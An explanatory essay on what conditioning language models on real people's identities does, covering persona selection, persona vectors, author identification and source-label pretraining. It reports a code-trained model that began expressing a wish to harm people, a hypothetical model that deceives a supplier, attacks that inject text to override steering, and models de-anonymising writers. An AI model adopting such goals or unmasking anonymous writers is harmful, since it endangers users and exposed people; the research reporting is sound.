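# What conditioning language models on real people's identities does to their competence and goals

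## What does it mean to condition a language model on a real person?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Conditioning a model on a real person means giving it information, in its input or its training data, that shifts these probabilities towards text connected with that person. The most common form is a request to a chatbot, such as "answer as Warren Buffett would" or "write the next email in the style of these ten". Users who do this mostly want the person's skill, but they may also get the person's opinions or ambitions, or they may get only the person's manner. Researchers have studied all of these outcomes, though often using job titles, fictional characters or historical dictators instead of the living experts that users have in mind.

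Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next words well in an enormous collection of documents (books, news, computer code, forum threads). The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It has no settled character and continues whatever text it is given, such as half a recipe or half a quarrel.

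Predicting human text well requires some model of humans. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that completing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. They also describe a short story completed by a base model, in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. A persona, in this usage, is the character a model is writing as, including that character's apparent knowledge, manner, values and goals.

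Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant with a stable character. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model, so the model already has a default character when a user asks it to write as somebody else.

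### Ways of bringing a person in

A developer can intervene as early as pretraining by adding source labels, which are tags that give a training document's origin or writer. A model trained with these labels throughout pretraining learns what kind of text follows each one, and a user can later type a label to get that kind of text. Bylines and usernames on ordinary web pages act as rough source labels.

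The easiest way to condition a language model on a real person is to put the person's name in the prompt. In-context examples, which are sample questions and answers placed in the prompt, take a little more work. They change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A list of biographical facts can have a similar effect, and researchers have tested whether a model given such facts also adopts the person's values.

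Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts, such as one person's collected essays. This changes the model's weights, so the effect outlasts the conversation. Steering instead changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that tracks a character or trait. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait in the output, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

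### Author, subject or role

A person can be a text's author, its subject, or a character in it, and a prompt that names the person seldom makes clear which is meant. Marie Curie is the author of her papers on radioactivity, the subject of her biographies, and, in a play about her life, a character whose lines someone else wrote.

The difference matters most for competence. When the Curie of the play explains radium, her explanation reflects the playwright's knowledge of chemistry. Marks and colleagues make a related point with a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. A reader who sees only that line cannot tell whether the author meant the character to be wrong, didn't know better, or was using the digits for something unrelated to the character, such as a coded message. A chatbot told to "act as Marie Curie" is in much the same position as the playwright, since similar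 text in its training data probably came from people doing impressions. A non-chemist's lively impression of a chemist would therefore be a good continuation.

It also helps to keep apart three things that an experimenter might measure:

- Competence is how well the output does on tasks with checkable answers.
- Values show in what the model endorses, condemns or refuses.
- Goals show in the outcomes it works towards when it acts over many steps.

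A model can talk like a person without gaining that person's skill or acting on the values it expresses. For example, it could praise patience and thrift in Warren Buffett's voice but pick stocks no better than before. It could also condemn deceit in conversation and then deceive a supplier when told to run a shop.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, which is one way to raise its competence score. Identity adoption is how firmly a model speaks as the person, including when challenged. Value drift is how far a persona changes what the model will say or do on questions of value. High identity adoption is weak evidence about a model's competence or values, because a model can insist that it is Marie Curie and still answer chemistry questions incorrectly.

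### A mixture of possible authors

A short formula captures most of what conditioning does. Let *a* stand for a possible author of the text so far. Then

p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(next word | text, *a*) × p(*a* | text)

The vertical bar means "given", and the Σ means "add up over all authors". The first factor on the right is how likely the next word would be if *a* were writing. The second is the probability that *a* is writing, given the text so far. We can call this second factor the model's belief about the author, although the program need not contain any such number.

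Suppose a proof breaks off halfway, and its author is either a mathematician, who writes the correct next step 90% of the time, or a student, who does so 30% of the time. If the text so far makes the mathematician 20% likely, the model should give the correct step a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. If something in the text establishes that the mathematician is writing, the probability rises to 90% without the model learning any new mathematics, because it no longer averages over the two possible authors.

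A reliable source label, seen on every document by a given writer during pretraining, fixes *a* and reduces the sum in this formula to a single term. A name in a prompt only shifts the probabilities of different values of *a*. The probability is still spread over several values because the name appears in profiles, parodies, school essays and chatbot transcripts as well as in the person's own work.

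Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, describes how far a prompt shifts the probability of a persona. It is easiest to apply to odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a persona by the ratio of how likely that evidence is with the persona to how likely it is without it. In a hypothetical example, a persona starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each biographical fact in the prompt is three times as likely if the persona is writing as if it is not.

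| Facts in the prompt | Odds on the persona | Probability | Gain from the last fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 2 points |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 5 points |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% | 13 points |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 24 points |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% | 26 points |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% | 17 points |
| 7 | 2,187 to 99 | 96% | 8 points |

Every fact is equally strong evidence, but the second adds 5 percentage points to the probability and the fifth adds 26. Each fact triples the odds, so the logarithm of the odds climbs in a straight line, while the probability has to stay between 0 and 1. When the probability is near 0, it almost equals the odds, and tripling a tiny number leaves it small. When the probability is near 1, it has little room left to rise. It rises fastest around even odds, so the curve is shaped like a flattened S. An experimenter who stopped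 at two facts would conclude that the prompt hardly matters.

Real models do follow a curve of this kind, at least for simple traits. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 in-context examples of a persona answering yes or no to questions about whether it would make a certain statement. The personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism, so types of character, with no real person among them. The share of answers that matched the persona stayed low, then rose fast, then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

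log odds on the persona = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *km*

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *N* is the number of examples, *γ* is the weight on the examples, *m* is the strength of any steering and *k* is the weight on the steering. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The formula was also good at predicting how many examples it would take for the persona to become dominant.

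Unlike the table, the formula has an exponent, 1−*α*, that is below one, so each further example counts for less than the one before. If *α* were 0.5, a value chosen here for round numbers, a prompt would need 16 facts to have the same effect as four do in the table, and 36 to have the effect of six. Biographical facts would probably show a similar decline, since facts about one life overlap.

The other addition is steering, which shifts the persona's starting probability whatever the prompt contains, whereas examples add evidence for the persona. Using the table's numbers, steering equivalent to two facts would give the persona a starting probability of 8%, and four facts would then raise it to 88%. The effects of the two methods add on the log-odds scale, so a modest amount of each can make a model adopt the persona when neither would be enough alone.

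This result only covers a choice between one persona and no persona, whereas a real name introduces many candidate personas at once. It also describes averages over many questions. Steering became unpredictable at large strengths, and it had no clear effect on one other small model.

### The persona selection model

The mixture formula describes a base model fairly naturally, but whether it still describes a chatbot after post-training is debated. The essay by Marks and colleagues makes the fullest case that it does. Its formal statement of *the persona selection model* makes four claims. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. Post-training updates that distribution, treating each training dialogue as evidence, so hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the reply gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation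 continues to shift which Assistant appears. Finally, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as a character, would do.

On this account, fine-tuning is itself a form of conditioning. The training text is evidence about who is writing, and the model generalises to whatever else such a person would write. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd results. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds then answered unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and gave 38 as the number of US states. Another model, fine-tuned to insert security holes into code, began expressing a wish to harm people. Nobody trained the models to do either, but people who used those bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, and someone who inserts security holes unasked may well be malicious.

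In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, the commenter argued, so supporters could also have cited a code-trained model that stayed friendly as evidence. A co-author of the essay replied that the training examples look egregious or malicious rather than careless, and that nobody could have presented a failure of the bird experiment as support. The critic disputed the first point, conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away, and asked for predictions registered in advance. That request seems fair, since the theory has mostly been used to explain results after the fact. The bird result is the better guide to conditioning on real people, because the model picked up a time and place that the training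 text only implied.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator and all the goals in its output belong to the characters. At the other extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. Several positions lie between these. For example, post-training might build a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona keeps the user talking, even though no persona wants that. Or one persona might be playing another, as an actor does.

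The last possibility matters for real people because a chatbot answering as Buffett may keep the Assistant's values if the Assistant is playing him, but may not if the persona has replaced the Assistant. Researchers have found a direction in model activations, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how far a model has moved from its default character, but the essay's evidence on whether the Assistant is still there behind a persona is mixed. In one test, the user's message announced a coin toss that would decide whether the Assistant got a task it liked or one it disliked, and broke off before the result. The Assistant had no say in the toss, since it was part of the user's message, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave 88% probability to the outcome with the task it liked and 1% to the other. Over many versions of the test, the base model behind it mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability.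 So the default character's preferences can affect text that is supposedly somebody else's, and they might affect an impersonation too.

It is also uncertain how long the theory will hold. Another commenter on LessWrong argued that heavy reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, breaks down the distinction between the Assistant and the model that simulates it. Marks and colleagues had not found the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they thought it plausible that it would become so.

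### Personas appear early in pretraining

One part of the persona selection model can be tested. If post-training selects a persona that was already available, base models should contain personas before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its pretraining.

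The researchers used four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, they wrote two descriptions of a character called Alex, one with the trait and one without, and had the model write what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and matched the description. They averaged the model's activations for each kind of answer, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. To test it, they added it to the activations while the model was writing about something neutral and measured how much more of the trait appeared.

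The vectors worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method fails on a model that cannot yet write coherent sentences. Evil reached full strength almost at once, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors taken from these very early snapshots still steered the finished, post-trained model, which matters for the theory because it means post-training kept existing directions and did not have to build them afresh. The directions did continue to change, since the cosine similarity between the early and final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). A second open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, although its first available snapshot comes later, at 1.4%.

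In a side experiment on the difference between subject and role, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector separately from descriptions of Alex, stories about Alex, and dialogues in which Alex speaks. Vectors taken from the stories raised the evil score of dialogues by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than vectors taken from dialogues did. Vectors taken from dialogues had a weak effect on stories, and possibly none. A model appears to draw on what it learns from reading about a character when it speaks as that character. The experiment tested one trait in an invented person, but if the same holds for real people, biographies and gossip will shape an impersonation along with the person's own writing.

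None of these four traits is an identity. A model could have a direction for cruelty very early in training and acquire anything like a usable representation of Marie Curie much later, or never.

### Can a model tell who wrote a text?

For the mixture formula to apply to particular people, p(*a* | text) must carry real information about individuals. One can test this by showing a model some text and asking who wrote it.

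*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest demonstration of the formula's logic. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Comparing these predictions can help identify who wrote a disputed text, and the method confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

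A general-purpose model has to represent all the writers in its training data. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from 125 words of an unpublished column, as she described in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It also identified her from a school progress report and a fifteen-year-old college application essay. A reader suggested that the model might start by assuming that anyone who asks it to identify a writer is Piper, because she has written about running this test. In the formula, that would be a high prior for Piper, and her own tests cannot rule it out. *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Semafor writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the training data may contain the book word for word.

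A much larger test has since shown that some models can name the writer of a single anonymous text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written by 3,342 people for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each model saw one review, with no list of candidates and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested with downloadable weights, for 5%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's score rose from 55% to 76% when it could choose from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

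Some of a model's ability to name the writer of a text certainly comes from knowing who works on what. On a separate set of published reviews, Fable named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time when it did not. Desai and colleagues also took 34 new papers and asked Opus to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the real authors for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus named an author for 76%. So the rest of the text adds a good deal to the topic, though that includes methods and favourite references as well as style. This mixture is not much of a problem for conditioning, because a person's habitual subjects and arguments are part of what a user wants to call up.

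Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the writer's work the model had probably seen. Fable identified the writer of 2% of comments by Reddit users with no recent activity in the relevant forum, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts there in the past year. For fiction, it identified the writer of 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. A model's answer when asked how well it knew a name predicted accuracy better than any outside measure that Desai and colleagues tried.

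A model that can name an author on request might still make no use of what it knows about that author when it continues a text. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving Opus the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, with no samples of their writing, and asking for two comments in each user's style. They then showed Opus the comments and asked who had written them. Of the 166 accounts that Opus had rated as familiar and had also identified from genuine comments, it recognised 74 (45%) from its own imitations. Of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify, it recognised none. Because Opus was judging its own imitations, they may match only its own idea of each user, and might not convince someone who knows that user. Even so, for some of the users Opus already knew, a username was enough for it to write something specific to that person.

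### What conditioning cannot supply

That proviso follows from the formula, because a mixture is a weighted average and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. In the invented example of the unfinished proof, evidence can raise the chance of a correct step to at most 90%, the figure the model has learned for the mathematician. If the model's version of the mathematician were right only 40% of the time, the ceiling would be 40%, however good the real mathematician is. Conditioning selects among behaviours the model has already learned and adds no knowledge.

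Conditioning can still help a lot when a model performs below its ceiling. Marks and colleagues note that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because mediocre code is a more likely continuation of most prompts. A prompt that makes an expert author more probable could bring out the better code. Longer reasoning can also help a model use faint knowledge. Desai and colleagues found that on Reddit accounts Fable rated as only a little familiar, it identified 8% of comments with brief reasoning and 44% with the longest. There were only 19 such accounts, but the gain was much larger than on accounts Fable did not know, where the same extra reasoning raised the rate from 0% to 8%.

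Some methods can add information or skills as well as select a persona. A prompt can give the model facts to use that weren't in its training data. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can teach the model new things. The persona selection model allows for such learning. For example, post-training teaches Anthropic's models a special syntax for calling software tools, which no persona from pretraining knows. It is unclear how much fine-tuning usually teaches. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seemed to gain real skill at chess puzzles. So when a model improves after training on one person's work, the gain might come from selection or from new learning, and an experiment has to be designed to distinguish them.

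Without such teaching, a model asked to write as someone it has never read has to draw on people it has read. Piper saw this when she asked Claude to identify friends who publish nothing under their own names from passages they had written. Claude named the wrong people, but several of them belonged to the same circle of friends as the real writers.

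## What happens when source and author labels are built into pretraining?

A source label attached throughout pretraining should identify a writer more reliably than a name in a prompt does. Researchers have used such labels for websites, topics, quality scores and countries, but hardly ever for named people. Most of the evidence is about websites, so applying it to people takes some inference.

In 2019 Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model whose training documents began with "control codes", such as the website or Reddit forum that a text came from. A user could then choose a code to set the style and subject of the output. In 2023 Korbak, Shi and colleagues labelled segments of pretraining text as good or bad, rather than by source, and then used the good tag to request good text from the trained model. The model still learned from the bad text, but as an example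 of what follows the bad tag. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tags can reduce undesirable output, even in response to prompts meant to provoke it, while preserving the model's other abilities.

### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on ordinary web data with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their method, MeCo, each document begins with the domain name of the site it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The model is trained to predict the document but not the domain name, which serves only as a clue. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the model trains on documents without the added domain names.

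The cooldown was essential because a model trained with addresses throughout came to depend on them. Without addresses, it averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model and 56.7 for MeCo.

These figures are for models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average as MeCo, so MeCo used 33% less data. Across four model sizes, MeCo raised the average by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. The effect also varied by task, with scores rising 5.2 points on elementary science questions and falling 1.6 points on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and estimated the random variation by repeating just the last tenth of one training run, which probably understates it.

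A user can still put an address in front of a prompt after the cooldown. On commonsense questions with no sample questions in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7%. Adding the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, raised this to 60.9%, and adding that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute a gain of this size to an invented address in their introduction, but to factmonster.com in their results. They also tested invented addresses, such as www.socialskillsassessment.com, writing one for each test without trial and error. These raised the average score by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary model. The prompts in that experiment already contained five sample questions, which may have reduced the benefit of adding an address.

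The trivia address is a clear case of elicitation, since it contains no information about the questions. With five sample questions and no address, the same model scored 63.8%, so the address alone helped about two-thirds as much as the samples. An expert's name used as a label might also work by elicitation.

The evidence on harmful text is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues had the models write 4,096 passages without a prompt and another 4,096 after the Wikipedia address, then scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. With the address, MeCo's output was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's unprompted output. But encyclopedia articles contain few insults, so the label may only have changed the genre. The test doesn't show what the model would endorse or refuse if asked for a moral opinion in the style of Wikipedia.

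### Why scrambled addresses work too

Gao and colleagues also trained a model on pages where a random string replaced the site's address, so every page from one site might begin with "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The string did not show whether the site was an encyclopedia or a gossip column, but the model's average score was still 56.7. Using short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave an average of 56.6. Cutting each address down to its ending, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2.

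Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents. They suggested that this may help the model identify which groups are worth learning from or build a better-organised representation of its training data. They did not establish which explanation is right.

If this is correct, the wording of an author label matters less than the set of documents attached to it. A developer could tag everything Marie Curie wrote with "author 48213", and training should benefit as much as if the tag were her name. A number might even work better, because her name would also bring in what the model had learned from texts about her, whereas the number would appear only on her own writing.

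Identifying an author by number has drawbacks too. An invented address like factquizmaster.com can work because its parts are familiar from elsewhere, but a random string that was never in the training data means nothing to the model, and neither would a number for an author who wasn't in the data. A familiar name could also help when the training data contains little of the person's own writing. Gao and colleagues did not report trying to steer a model with scrambled labels, so their result is about learning efficiency and doesn't show whether prompting with such a label would make the model write like the documents that carried it.

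Grouping documents under a label also affects values, because the model learns to associate the label with everything that distinguishes those documents from the rest, and nothing marks some of those differences as skill and others as opinion. Suppose an investor's letters combine careful accounting with contempt for regulators. A label attached to those letters would predict both, so a user who typed it to get the accounting would probably get the contempt as well. How much of each would depend on how often each appeared in the letters. The label would not convey a belief that the investor never wrote down, however strongly it guided the investor's decisions.

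Labels on small groups of documents contributed to MeCo's gain. Even Wikipedia, the most common site in the training data, supplied only 0.26% of the documents. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses of only the 2% most common sites, each with more than about 100 documents, and marked the others as "unknown", the model did not match full MeCo. This is encouraging for labeling individual authors, few of whom have hundreds of documents online. But the gain was in average test scores, and a model could benefit from thousands of small groups without learning any one of them well enough to imitate it.

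### When labels make a model worse

Author labels identify who is writing, so the model gets less practice at working that out. In the mixture formula, labelled training has the model practise predicting the next word given an author, p(next word | text, *a*), but gives it little practice at recognising the author from the text, p(*a* | text), which it needs to do when a user supplies no label.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages so they could control exactly what a label revealed. A program produced each string by expanding a starting symbol five times, each time using one of two sets of rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The labels stated which rule sets the program had used for the first expansion, the first three or all five. Half of the training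 strings carried these labels, and the other half had blanks in their place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | One level labelled | Three levels labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
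| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Given five symbols, the model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings correctly, while the model trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, all the label-trained models matched or slightly outperformed the model trained without labels. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to identify the rule sets from the models' activations. After five symbols, they did no better than chance for the models trained with three or five labels, which supports the explanation that those models had failed to infer which grammar the string came from. When given the labels, the label-trained models predicted the strings much better than without them.

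A model pretrained with author labels could have the same weakness. It might write very well as a given person when given that person's label, but be worse than an ordinary model at picking up a stranger's style from a two-line email. The size of the effect in real models is uncertain because artificial strings are unlike prose, and because Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout training, whereas MeCo ends with a cooldown period of training without labels.

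### Which labels help

Results on real web pages fit part of this pattern. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, using a different kind of label for each model. With five sample questions in the prompt, the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for an ordinary model, and it matched the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. Without sample questions, the gain almost vanished (46.9 against 46.7), much as the results on artificial grammars would suggest.

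Two other labels, a whole-number quality score and one of 576 combinations of topic and format, did not speed up training. Adding the quality score to the address eliminated the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues also tested MeCo and found no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because their data, models and test software differed from MeCo's. Two laboratories have found that addresses help, but it is less certain that MeCo's particular recipe does.

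The topic labels were still useful for steering. When Fan and colleagues supplied a suitable topic and format at test time, the average score rose from 46.7 to 47.5, a slightly larger gain than the address-trained model got from a suitable address. So a label that doesn't improve training may still help steer the model, and an experiment with author names would have to measure the two effects separately.

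They also describe a way to exaggerate a label's effect. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method computes the scores with and without the label and combines them:

adjusted score = score without label + *γ* × (score with label − score without label)

The label has no effect when *γ* is 0 and its ordinary effect when *γ* is 1. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5, which pushes the text beyond what the model would predict for that source. Doing the same with Curie's name would probably strengthen her mannerisms along with anything useful.

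The quality and topic labels seem to have failed to speed up training because they were too coarse. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used a quality score about ten times finer, which saved as much training data as addresses did. Free-form descriptions of topic and format also helped, though less. An author's name is a fine-grained label too, which is some reason to expect it to help. The follow-up also complicates the grouping explanation, because the page-specific part of an address gave a benefit beyond that of the site's name. That part often summarises the page, which an author's name does only for people who keep to one subject.

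In the same follow-up, Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of 13 writers wrote each of 2,157 Guardian articles, using a model's activations partway through its layers. The classifier did best on models trained with web addresses or free-form topics, and worst on the model trained without labels. So source labels can help a model represent individual writers more distinctly, even when the labels don't name them. The test was easy, though, because there were only 13 writers and journalists often have regular subjects.

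A person's label would also have to make the model give that person's answer where people disagree. The closest evidence comes from labels for countries. For *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and measured how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for each of two countries when the label changed. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels switched correctly on 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without labels but given the same ones in the prompt. Labelled pretraining therefore added less than three percentage points to what labels in the prompt achieved alone. It might add a different amount for people, because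 ordinary text contains much more about which facts belong to which country than about what most individuals think.

These experiments all used small models, but the practice has spread to larger ones. StepFun put content type, language, domain and source labels in front of the pretraining text for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which has 196 billion parameters.

### Training on each author's earlier texts

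A sample of an author's writing can also serve as the author label. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) continued training Llama 3.1 8B, an already pretrained open model, on 7 million documents by about 118,000 anonymised people. The documents included blog posts, tweets, product reviews and books. The researchers joined each person's documents together, in date order where they had dates, instead of shuffling them, so that the model learned to predict a text from what the same person had written before.

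They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict eight things: the star ratings of four kinds of review, the stance and sentiment of tweets, and bloggers' occupations and ages. The author-trained model with earlier texts did better on all eight than the original model reading each text alone, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The score for occupation rose from 47.5 to 54.7 out of 100, and the score for book ratings rose from 59.9 to 61.9.

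In a control test, giving the original model the bloggers' other posts raised its occupation score to 53.6, so most of the author-trained model's gain on that task came from the extra text. On book reviews, earlier texts made the original model worse (57.8), and only the author-trained model improved with them. On stance and sentiment, a model trained on the same documents without grouping them by author did best. Few people in those two datasets had earlier tweets for a model to use.

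An author's earlier texts can also mislead a model. In one example, a model fine-tuned to use them predicted one star for an enthusiastic four-star restaurant review, apparently because the same person's other reviews were full of complaints.

Soni and colleagues trained only about 0.17% of the model's parameters, so training more of them might have had larger effects. Their tests measure how well a model can infer a person's views and characteristics. A model can predict that someone opposes abortion without adopting that view, or identify an engineer without becoming better at engineering. None of the eight tasks required the model to write as the person or to solve a problem with the person's skill.

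### A control channel that text cannot overwrite

A label at the top of a document is only text, and the text after it can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. If the model has to infer the source from the words so far, whoever writes those words controls the inference, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. Similarly, a model writing as a cautious investor could drift toward writing like a gambler if the user keeps talking like one.

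To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE, a pair of models with 3 billion and 400 million parameters that keep the label out of the text. Each model has an encoder, which reads a list of features that the coming text should have or lack, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's output as it writes the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so nothing a user types into the decoder's text can change how the encoder represents the features.

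The features came from a different model, Gemma 3 4B. Castillo and colleagues split the training documents into short segments, ran each through Gemma, and recorded which recognisable patterns appeared in its activations. After filtering the patterns and merging similar ones, they had 844 features for the larger model, each with a short description. They also spliced documents together so that the earlier text was often little help in predicting what came next, which pushed the decoder to rely on the features.

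Information theory gives a way to express this incentive. Let *C* be the text so far, *Y* the next segment, *F* that segment's features, and *H* uncertainty. A model that has only the text so far can't reduce its average uncertainty about the next segment below *H*(*Y* | *C*). If it also has the features, the limit falls to *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*). The difference between these limits is the information the features add about the next segment. The larger it is, the more the decoder gains by using the features.

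The separation is incomplete because text can still influence the features indirectly. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text so far, and steering blends the user's settings with those predictions. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect it would take access to the model's internals.

The researchers tested the method by having the larger model bring 100 concepts into its replies while a second model judged how strongly each concept appeared. MANCELLE steered replies more strongly than prompting, activation steering or small concept-specific fine-tunes did on Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size. Activation steering came close only at strengths that ruined the text. Prompting two stronger small models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, worked about as well as MANCELLE and produced better replies overall, though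 both models had trained on more than twenty times as much text.

The difference was larger when an automated attacker added text to the instruction, for 50 of the concepts, to try to remove the concept from the reply.

| Steering method | Share of concept score left after the attack |
|---|---|
| MANCELLE, features set from example texts | 92% |
| MANCELLE, features set from a one-sentence description | 88% |
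| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 19% |

The fine-tuned Pythia looks nearly as robust here, and it steered more strongly than MANCELLE before the attack. But when an attacker could directly optimise the numbers fed into the model, Pythia kept at most 42% of its score, while MANCELLE kept at least 81%. MANCELLE's advantage disappeared when an attacker could alter activations deep inside the model. The separate channel also did better in a comparison at 400 million parameters with the same data and training recipe, so Pythia's age alone does not explain the result.

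Robust control did not make the model more capable. MANCELLE scored 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to their training data, which they repeated nearly ten times. The 844 features are properties of text, and nobody has tested whether some combination of them could distinguish one chemist from another. The researchers chose general features because adding a new label means pretraining the model again, and using people's names in the channel would bring back that problem.

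### Labels that name the author

No public study appears to have pretrained a model with named-author labels and then measured both its competence and its values under different names. Synthetic Persona Pretraining adds first-person reflections to the training data to install a chosen persona, and fine-tuning on one author's books starts from an already pretrained model, so neither fills this gap.

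The nearest case is Grover, a model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built to study machine-written propaganda (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). They pretrained it on 120 gigabytes of news, with separate fields for each article's website, date, authors, headline and body. During training they randomly left fields out so that Grover could write an article from any combination of the other fields, or guess the authors from the article.

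Grover predicted article text better when it had all the other fields. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the largest version reached 8.7. Zellers and colleagues did not report how much of this came from the author field, and a headline probably reveals far more than a byline. When they asked people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed, propaganda that Grover had rewritten scored 2.42 out of 3, against 2.19 for the human originals. These ratings measure how convincing the writing was, so they don't show whether Grover reported more accurately under a good journalist's name.

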